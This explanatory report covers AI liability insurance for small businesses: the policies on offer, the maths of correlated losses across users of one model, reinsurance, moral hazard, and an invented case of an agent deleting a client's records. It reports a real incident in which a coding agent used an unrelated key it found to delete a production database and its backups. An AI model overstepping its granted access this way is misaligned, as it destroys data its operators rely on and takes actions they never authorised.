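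| AIUC-1-backed policy | Vendors with certified agents | Agents' mistakes, such as wrong information | None given | AIUC-1 certificate |

HSB, an American insurer owned by the reinsurer Munich Re, offers the product aimed most directly at small businesses, which launched in March 2026 (Musselwhite, 2026, *Munich Re’s HSB launches AI Liability Insurance for small businesses*). It restores much of the cover that the ISO forms remove. HSB's examples include a cleaning robot that runs into a customer and a copyright claim over AI-generated messages to customers. The description doesn't mention purely financial loss, so the product probably wouldn't pay for a false refund promise. According to the launch announcement, partner insurers would add the cover to their business policies once regulators approved, rather than HSB selling it directly, so a shop has to ask its own insurer.

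Testudo's plans, as Big I described them before Testudo launched, suit the letting agency better. The policy would cover other people's financial losses from negligent AI errors, and Testudo had customer service chatbots in mind. Testudo would not require a long audit, and would not insure companies that develop AI or adapt it for sale. The policy is "claims-made", so it covers claims that arrive while it is in force. If an agency cancels in June and a tenant complains in July about an answer from May, the agency is not covered unless it has bought an extension.

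Armilla covers a much longer list of losses. In January 2026, Armilla AI (2026) announced that it had raised its limit to $25 million per organisation. Its policy covers financial losses from invented answers, agents that use tools wrongly and accidental disclosures. It also covers the cost of defending some regulatory investigations, and fines where the law allows insurance to pay them. Each policy comes with an independent certification of the AI system. Armilla says its customers range from growing AI companies to America's largest corporations, so a vendor with 40 clients might qualify more easily than one of its clients.

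In February, Armilla and the insurer Chaucer launched a combined arrangement called Vanguard AI. Chaucer pays first for attacks, outages and technology services, and Armilla pays when the AI itself fails without a cyberattack. If one incident involves both, rules set in advance divide the claim by type of harm. This would help if an agent were hijacked, since two separate insurers might each argue that the other should pay.

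Munich Re has offered some of its AI cover since 2018. The quality and stability of the model determine the premium, according to Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Some versions cover lawsuits, including claims that AI discriminated against job applicants. Others pay when a model misses a performance target, without requiring proof of legal liability. In a version sold with the insurer Mosaic, the target might be to detect 95% of defects on a production line, according to The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*.

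A performance target works well for a system that makes the same measurable decision thousands of times, but less well for an occasional expensive mistake. If a vendor guarantees that 98% of 1,000 answers will be correct and 985 are, the insurer pays nothing for the 15 wrong ones, even if one of them cost £10,000. Mosaic also needs past data comparing the model's predictions with what happened, which a letting agency with a new chatbot doesn't have.

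The AI voice company ElevenLabs (2026) announced on 11 February that it was the first company with an insurance policy backed by AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents. ElevenLabs' agents went through 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories. The company says customers can now insure risks such as an agent giving wrong information. Its announcement doesn't name the insurer or list what the policy excludes.

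A dental practice that uses an ElevenLabs agent to answer the phone should not assume that this policy protects it. Customers have to get their own agents certified, though ElevenLabs says that building on its platform takes them up to 75% of the way to certification, and one customer finished in four weeks. That is a lot of work for a practice with one receptionist to insure a phone line. The practice would do better to ask the vendor that set up the agent whether it has a certificate and a policy, and whether the policy covers patients' claims against the practice.

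American contractors have fewer options. Trades Coverage found no separate policy approved by state regulators that replaces the AI cover they are losing. By contrast, businesses could buy cyber insurance when insurers excluded hacking from ordinary policies.

### How one fault becomes hundreds of claims

Insurance works best when losses are independent. If a fire destroys a shop in Leeds, a shop in Cardiff is no more likely to burn down, so an insurer with thousands of shops can predict its total yearly claims quite well. But thousands of shops may use the same AI model, and a fault in the model can affect them all in the same week. Insurers call this *correlated loss*. Lyons gives the example of a badly adjusted AI camera on a production line, which can pass a run of faulty products before anyone notices, so that the insurer faces thousands of identical claims instead of one.

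Suppose an insurer sells N = 1,000 policies, each with a probability p = 1% of a loss L = $100,000 in a year. The expected total loss is N × p × L, or $1 million, whether or not the losses are related. The *standard deviation*, which measures how far the total typically differs from this, depends strongly on how they are related.

Count each policy as 1 if it has a loss and 0 if it doesn't. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) for one policy is p(1 − p). For the whole group, the insurer adds the variances of all N policies and a further term for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs. If the correlation between any two policies is ρ, each of these terms is ρp(1 − p). In dollars, this gives:

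Variance of the total = L² × N × p(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

If the losses are independent, ρ is 0 and the standard deviation is $100,000 × √9.9, or about $0.31 million. The insurer will then pay out more than $2 million in fewer than one year in 500. If ρ is 0.1, the expression in square brackets rises from 1 to 100.9, and the standard deviation rises to about $3.2 million, ten times as large.

With a correlation of 0.1, the chance that any particular policyholder has a loss in a given year is about 11%, instead of 1%, if another policyholder has one that year.

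Selling more policies normally makes an insurer's results steadier, but it hardly helps here.

| Policies | Expected total | Standard deviation if independent | Standard deviation if ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $1 million | $0.31 million | $3.2 million |
| 10,000 | $10 million | $0.99 million | $31 million |
| 100,000 | $100 million | $3.1 million | $315 million |

As the insurer grows, the standard deviation of its total losses falls from 31% of the expected total to 3% if losses are independent, but stays at about 315% if they are correlated.

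Many patterns of loss have a correlation of 0.1. In one of them, the shared model works normally in 99 years out of 100, and the insurer pays an average of $0.68 million in those years. In the other year, the model fails badly, 323 of the 1,000 policyholders have a loss, and the insurer owes $32.3 million. An insurer that started selling AI cover in 2025 could have many good years before discovering that its prices were too low.

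The insurer also needs about $31 million from investors to be able to pay in the bad year. If investors want 8% a year for putting their money at risk, this costs the insurer about $2.5 million a year, or $2,500 per policy. The premium would have to be about $3,500 before expenses, although the expected loss is only $1,000. If losses were independent, $1 million from investors would be ample, and the premium would be about $1,080. A small organisation may therefore pay over three times as much for the same average risk just because it uses the same model as everyone else.

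The figure of 0.1 is an assumption, and insurers have too little history to measure the real one. It probably varies with the type of failure. If a shop leaves last year's price list in its chatbot's folder, only its own chatbot is affected, so such losses should be nearly independent. A faulty model update or a new method of prompt injection could affect many customers at once. An insurer could reasonably cover the first kind cheaply and treat the second separately, but it would have to find out why a chatbot gave a wrong answer, which is often hard.

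An insurer can reduce the correlation by spreading its policies over different models. If the 1,000 policyholders were divided equally among ten unrelated models, and the correlation of 0.1 applied only between users of the same model, the standard deviation would fall from $3.2 million to about $1.0 million. With three models, it would be $1.8 million. The market is closer to the three-model case, and the models aren't completely unrelated, since some prompt injections that work on one also work on others. Many small customers also couldn't tell their insurer which model their software uses.

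### What reinsurance and limits can do

*Reinsurance* is insurance for insurers. The insurer in the example might cover the first $3 million of its yearly losses itself and pay a reinsurer to cover the next $20 million. In the bad year, the reinsurer would pay $20 million and the insurer $12.3 million. The reinsurer may charge less than investors would, because most of its other losses come from storms and earthquakes, which are unrelated to faulty model updates.

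This works only while AI is a small part of the reinsurer's business. If 20 similar insurers buy the same protection and their customers all use the same model, one failure costs the reinsurer $400 million. Munich Re's difficulties with AI insurance included this build-up of risk among clients that use similar models, according to an interview with the podcast Data Science Conversations.

Limits protect the insurer by leaving part of the loss with the policyholder. If the insurer pays at most $25,000 per policy, its bill in the bad year falls from $32.3 million to $8.1 million, and each affected organisation bears $75,000. The insurer could instead cap its total payout for any one model failure at $10 million. Each of the 323 policyholders would then receive about $31,000 of its $100,000 loss. A policyholder can't predict this payment from its own policy limit, because it depends on how many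 others the same failure affects.

A trade body could form a *mutual*, an insurer owned by its policyholders. This can work well for ordinary mistakes, because the members know their trade and don't have to pay outside shareholders. But if the members are 1,000 letting agencies that all use the same chatbot, the mutual would concentrate the risk of a model failure instead of spreading it. It would need to buy reinsurance or exclude failures that affect many members at once.

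### Whether insurers will make AI safer

Supporters of AI insurance often argue that it will reduce accidents as well as pay for them, because insurers gain when their customers are careful. Fortune (2025) reports that AIUC, an insurer that makes this argument, prices its policies according to how safe the AI system is. But insurance can also make people less careful, since somebody else will pay for the harm, a problem economists call *moral hazard*.

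The deployer in an earlier example could pay someone $600 to approve outgoing emails, which would cut its chance of a $100,000 loss from 2% to 1%. With insurance and a $10,000 deductible, these checks save the deployer only $100 on average and save the insurer $900. The deployer will probably stop checking unless the insurer offers a discount for it. Any discount between $500 and $900 would leave both better off. However, the insurer has to know that the checks happen, and it can't easily tell a careful reader from someone who clicks "approve" on everything.

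In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks when insurers' efforts to reduce risk outweigh moral hazard. Insurers can charge riskier customers more, monitor them, refuse to cover them or investigate their claims. They can also pay for research that no single customer would fund. For example, American car insurers jointly fund an institute that develops safety technology and publishes crash ratings. But Trout also cites cases where insurers set premiums too low to win business, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information.

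Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only if something already makes companies less careful than they should be and the insurer can correct it. Companies may be less careful, for example, when they have too few assets to pay for the harm they cause. Trout reports that compulsory insurance has improved outcomes for environmental damage. The insurance has to be compulsory because a company that could never pay a large claim has little reason to buy protection against one.

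Trout writes about frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. He finds the most scope for insurers in rare catastrophes that harm outsiders, such as a model that escapes during testing and commits major cybercrimes. He finds much less in small accidents and those that harm a product's own customers, because customers already punish bad products to some extent. His examples of small product accidents include a consumer who follows an AI model's faulty advice, which is close to what happened to the letting agency's tenant.

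Trout works for AIUC, which gains if people believe that insurance makes AI safer, although the company did not fund his research. His findings partly undercut AIUC's sales argument, since it sells cover for everyday mistakes such as an AI inventing a company policy. His employment is therefore less reason for caution than it would be if the findings were simply favourable. He also thinks that the market won't produce the best arrangement for catastrophes on its own, and suggests that governments require the few leading developers to insure against them, preferably through one specialised insurer or mutual.

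Unlike frontier developers, many small deployers have too few assets to pay for even a moderate loss, so insurers have a real problem to correct. But an insurer that can afford to send experts to a developer paying millions in premiums can't afford to send them to a small deployer such as a florist. If an inspection costs $600 and halves an expected loss of $1,000, the insurer saves $500 in expected claims and is $100 worse off overall.

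Testing the vendor's product instead makes much more financial sense for the insurer. Suppose 1,000 policyholders use the same booking software and a thorough test costs $20,000, or $20 each. If the vendor fixes the problems found and this cuts each policyholder's expected loss by a tenth, the insurer saves $100 per policy. A shared model makes the risk harder to insure, but it also lowers the cost of inspection per policy. The test would still miss each organisation's own instructions, permissions and price lists. To manage those risks, the insurer has little more than a questionnaire and a deductible.

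Insurers also face *adverse selection*, in which the customers most likely to claim are the most eager to buy. Suppose half the buyers are florists with an expected AI loss of $200 a year and half are makers of medicines apps with an expected loss of $1,800. If the insurer can't tell them apart, it must charge $1,000 on average. Most florists will decline, and the price will rise towards $1,800 for those who remain.

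The new exclusions may make this worse. When an ordinary business policy covered AI without mentioning it, the florists and the app makers all paid for that cover. Once the insurer excludes AI and sells the cover as an option, the organisations that expect AI losses are more likely to buy it. HSB's plan to add AI cover to other insurers' business policies could avoid much of this problem, but only if those insurers add it for every customer.

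CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues that insurers are now regulating AI "by withdrawal", since an activity that businesses can't insure is in effect forbidden. This may be true of a hospital whose lenders or clients demand proof of insurance. A florist is more likely to renew its policy without reading the new AI exclusion and keep using its chatbot. The exclusion then makes the florist no safer and leaves it to bear any loss the policy no longer covers.

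Insurers have begun to ask about AI. Panos Leledakis, who trains insurance advisers, told Andrews that colleagues were looking at whether a business had an AI policy, controlled access to its data and trained its staff. He could not confirm that any of these checks was yet standard or decisive across the industry. An agency that has tested its chatbot and kept its logs can offer an insurer better evidence than a written AI policy, but it should ask whether that evidence will earn a discount.

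## One loss followed through law, contract and insurance

The following case is invented. A twelve-person American software firm manages records for other businesses and pays a model provider $18,000 a year for the model behind its agent. One night the agent, which should only have archived duplicates, deletes a wholesaler's order history. The wholesaler loses $300,000. The firm is liable for all of it and has $100,000 in reserves.

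Something similar happened on 24 April 2026 to PocketOS, a small company whose software handles bookings and payments for car rental firms. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that a programming agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 hit a login problem in a test version of the software. The agent found a digital key in an unrelated file and used it to delete the live database and its backups in nine seconds. Some rental firms then couldn't find the records of customers who had come to collect their cars. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Unlike the wholesaler in the invented case, PocketOS eventually got its data back.

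### What the firm has to pay

This formula gives the firm's retained risk:

Retained risk = amount owed to the client − insurance payment − recourse

With no insurance and no liability cap in its contract with the wholesaler, the firm owes $300,000. It can normally recover at most a year's fees from the model provider, so it bears at least $282,000. If the provider breached nothing, the firm bears the full $300,000.

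Suppose the firm has errors and omissions insurance that pays up to $250,000 above a $10,000 deductible. The firm pays the first $10,000 and the last $40,000. If its contract also caps what it owes the wholesaler at $60,000, the firm pays only the deductible.

| Firm's protection | Owed to client | Insurer pays | Firm bears before recourse | Firm bears after recovering $18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
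| None | $300,000 | $0 | $300,000 | $282,000 |
| Insurance | $300,000 | $250,000 | $50,000 | $32,000 |
| $60,000 cap | $60,000 | $0 | $60,000 | $42,000 |
| Insurance and $60,000 cap | $60,000 | $50,000 | $10,000 | $0 |

These figures assume that the cap is valid, that the policy covers an agent's mistakes and that nobody has legal costs. The last column also assumes that the firm gets its own money back before the insurer receives anything. In the bottom row, the firm keeps $10,000 of the $18,000 and the insurer gets $8,000.

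The $18,000 figure is optimistic. Anthropic's terms, for example, exclude lost data, so the firm might recover nothing. An American customer would also have to arbitrate the dispute in San Francisco, which could easily cost more than $18,000. OpenAI's exception for gross negligence probably wouldn't help, because the firm's own settings had let the agent delete the records.

The cap on the firm's liability to the wholesaler leaves the wholesaler with $240,000 of the loss, and a wholesaler with a good lawyer may refuse to sign. A cap of $260,000 would be much fairer. If the insurance pays, the firm still bears only its $10,000 deductible, and the wholesaler receives $200,000 more than under the lower cap. But the firm would then depend on its insurer, because it couldn't pay $260,000 itself.

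### Details that change the insurance payment

The deductible may reduce the amount of cover. IRMI's *Self-Insured Retentions versus Deductibles* explains that an ordinary deductible usually counts towards the policy's yearly limit, while a "self-insured retention" usually doesn't. The figures in the table are for a deductible that doesn't count towards the limit. If it does, the insurer pays at most $240,000, and the insured firm with no cap bears $60,000 instead of $50,000.

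Legal costs can matter more. Philadelphia Consolidated Holding Corp.'s *Technology Errors and Omissions Coverage Form* (2014) counts them towards the limit, though some policies pay them in addition to it. If the firm's lawyers cost $40,000, such a policy has $210,000 left for the wholesaler, and the firm bears $90,000. If the deductible also counts towards the limit, the firm bears $100,000, its entire reserve.

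An insurer that has paid a claim can usually pursue whoever caused the loss, a right called *subrogation*. Here the insurer takes over the firm's claim against the model provider, still subject to the $18,000 cap. The insurer and the firm may then disagree about who keeps the money. Under the "made-whole" rule, the policyholder recovers its whole loss before the insurer gets anything. National Law Review's *Navigating Recovery Allocation Provisions* (2024) calls this well-established law. But Gold and Horkovich, two lawyers who represent policyholders, say in *Policyholder Considerations for Insurance Company Subrogation* (2025) that American courts follow the rule to varying degrees and that a policy can override it.

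In one case, a hacker stole $10 million from the software company RealPage. RealPage's insurer paid about $1 million. When law enforcement recovered $2 million of the rest, the insurer claimed $1 million of it, although RealPage was still millions short. The trial court rejected the insurer's claim.

An insurance policy in the City of Santa Ana's public records sets its own order for sharing recovered money. Anyone who paid more than the policy's limit is repaid first, then the insurer, then everyone else. If the firm's liability to the wholesaler is uncapped, the firm has paid $40,000 above the limit, so it would receive the whole $18,000. If that liability is capped at $60,000, the claim stays below the limit, so the insurer would receive the $18,000 and the firm would still bear $10,000.

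The firm should also ask its insurer before settling with the model provider. Many policies forbid the policyholder from weakening the insurer's right to recover, so accepting $5,000 from the provider could put the $250,000 at risk.

### Why the average cost is misleading

If the chance of this loss is 2% a year, the expected loss is 2% of $300,000, or $6,000 a year, which is a third of what the firm pays for the model. But on average the firm would lose nothing in 49 years out of 50 and owe three times its reserves in the other. The chance of at least one such loss in ten years is 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰). If the firm saved $6,000 a year, it would take more than 33 years to build up the missing $200,000, and the loss could happen in the first year.

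If the invented firm spends $1.5 million a year, its $100,000 in cash covers about 24 days. The typical small American business had less in 2025, enough for 17.6 days of spending, according to JPMorganChase figures in Coleman Report's *Main Street Monday*. A $50,000 loss would leave the invented firm with about 12 days' cash, which would be uncomfortable but probably survivable.

Insurance usually costs more than the insurer expects to pay out. Here the insurer expects to pay 2% of $250,000, or $5,000 a year, and might charge $7,500. The firm would still bear $50,000 of any loss, which adds an average of $1,000 a year. With insurance, the firm would therefore pay an average of $8,500 a year, $2,500 more than without it.

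The insurance can still be worth buying, because bankruptcy would cost the owners more than their reserves. Suppose the business is worth another $400,000 to them if it keeps running, and no bank will lend it $200,000 just after it has destroyed a client's records. An uninsured loss would then cost the owners $500,000, or $10,000 a year on average. That is more than the $8,500 premium, even without counting the twelve people who would lose their jobs.

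The owners might decide differently if the business were worth nothing beyond its reserves. If it is a limited company, they can normally lose only the $100,000, an average of $2,000 a year, so it would make little sense for them to pay $7,500 for insurance. The wholesaler would bear the other $200,000 because the firm would be unable to pay it, a situation Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) analyses. A wholesaler that hands over its records should therefore ask for proof of insurance as well as a promise to pay.

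### Four changes to the case

The next table starts from the two insured versions of the case and changes one fact at a time. All figures are before recourse.

| Change | Firm bears with no cap | Firm bears with $60,000 cap |
|---|---|---|
| None | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| The policy excludes AI | $300,000 | $60,000 |
| The injured person is an EU consumer | $50,000, if the policy covers injury | $50,000, if the policy covers injury |
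| Someone can reverse the deletion | About $4,000 | About $4,000 |
| The audit certificate is for an older model | $50,000, if the insurer still pays | $10,000, if the insurer still pays |

**An AI exclusion** in the firm's policy would, with no cap, turn a loss the firm could survive into one it couldn't. With the $60,000 cap, the firm would still have $40,000 in reserves, so a low cap is useful protection against a gap in the policy. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that these exclusions are spreading through errors and omissions policies, the kind the firm relies on.

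Older wording may be better for the firm. Embroker's *Technology E&O and Cyber Insurance Coverage Part* (2023) covers an "act, error, omission, or misstatement" in technology services, and its exclusions don't mention AI, so it probably covers the wholesaler's claim. The same form covers accidental destruction of the firm's own data "because of human error", but an insurer could argue that an AI agent's error doesn't count.

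A policy can also cover AI but pay very little. Salangsang (2026), in *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*, warns that a cyber policy with a $5 million limit might pay only $500,000 for an AI claim. If the firm's errors policy also capped AI claims at 10% of its limit, it would pay $25,000 and the firm would bear $275,000. Salangsang adds that some insurers exclude AI failures that hit many customers at once. If a faulty model update had caused deletions at hundreds of firms, this firm might have no cover.

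**An injured EU consumer.** The European Union's Product Liability Directive gives a business like the wholesaler no claim, so suppose instead that the firm sells a version of its agent to EU families for keeping medical notes on elderly relatives. The agent deletes a note about an allergy, and a woman suffers an injury that costs her $300,000. If the product was defective and first went on sale after 8 December 2026, no contract term can limit what the firm owes her.

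The $60,000 cap then has no effect, and an uninsured firm would owe the full $300,000. Even if the firm has errors insurance, the policy may not cover injuries. Embroker's form covers them only if no other policy pays, and it requires the firm to hold at least $1 million of general liability insurance. Insurers may add an AI exclusion to that general liability policy too.

Suppose the agent's account can only move records to a holding area, and permanent deletion needs a key the agent can't reach. The firm notices the mistake the next morning and restores the files. The wholesaler's lost day of work and the firm's staff time cost perhaps $4,000 in total. That is less than the deductible, so the firm pays all of it, whatever the terms of its policy or contracts.

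PocketOS recovered its data because its cloud host, Railway, kept separate disaster backups. According to Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's website already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but a program that sent the same command directly could delete the data at once. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to commands sent directly. The key the agent found gave access to PocketOS's whole account, although Railway offered keys limited to a single project.

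A delay of 48 hours may be too short for a small firm. If an agent deletes records at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the delay ends at 6 p.m. on Sunday, before anyone is back at work. The firm should choose a delay longer than its longest holiday closure and try restoring a file before it needs to.

Even an imperfect safeguard greatly reduces the risk. If restoring the records fails one time in 20, the expected loss still falls from $6,000 a year to $376, and the chance of a $300,000 loss in the next ten years falls from 18% to about 1%.

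**A certificate for an older model.** The firm owes the same amount whether the certificate is current or out of date, because the case already assumes that the firm is liable and a certificate doesn't cover any of the loss. But the insurer might refuse to pay if it had made a current certificate a condition of cover, or if the firm had told it that an auditor had tested the model the firm now uses. The result would be the same as under an AI exclusion.

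Making deletion reversible matters most of the four changes. It usually prevents most of the loss, for the wholesaler as well as the firm, while the others affect who pays the $300,000. It also works without a lawsuit, and the firm can do it without anyone's agreement if its software allows it. But it helps only with actions that someone can undo. If the same agent could email the wholesaler's files to a stranger, the firm would need to remove that permission or have a person approve each email. An AI exclusion in the firm's insurance policy would then again be the most expensive thing to overlook.
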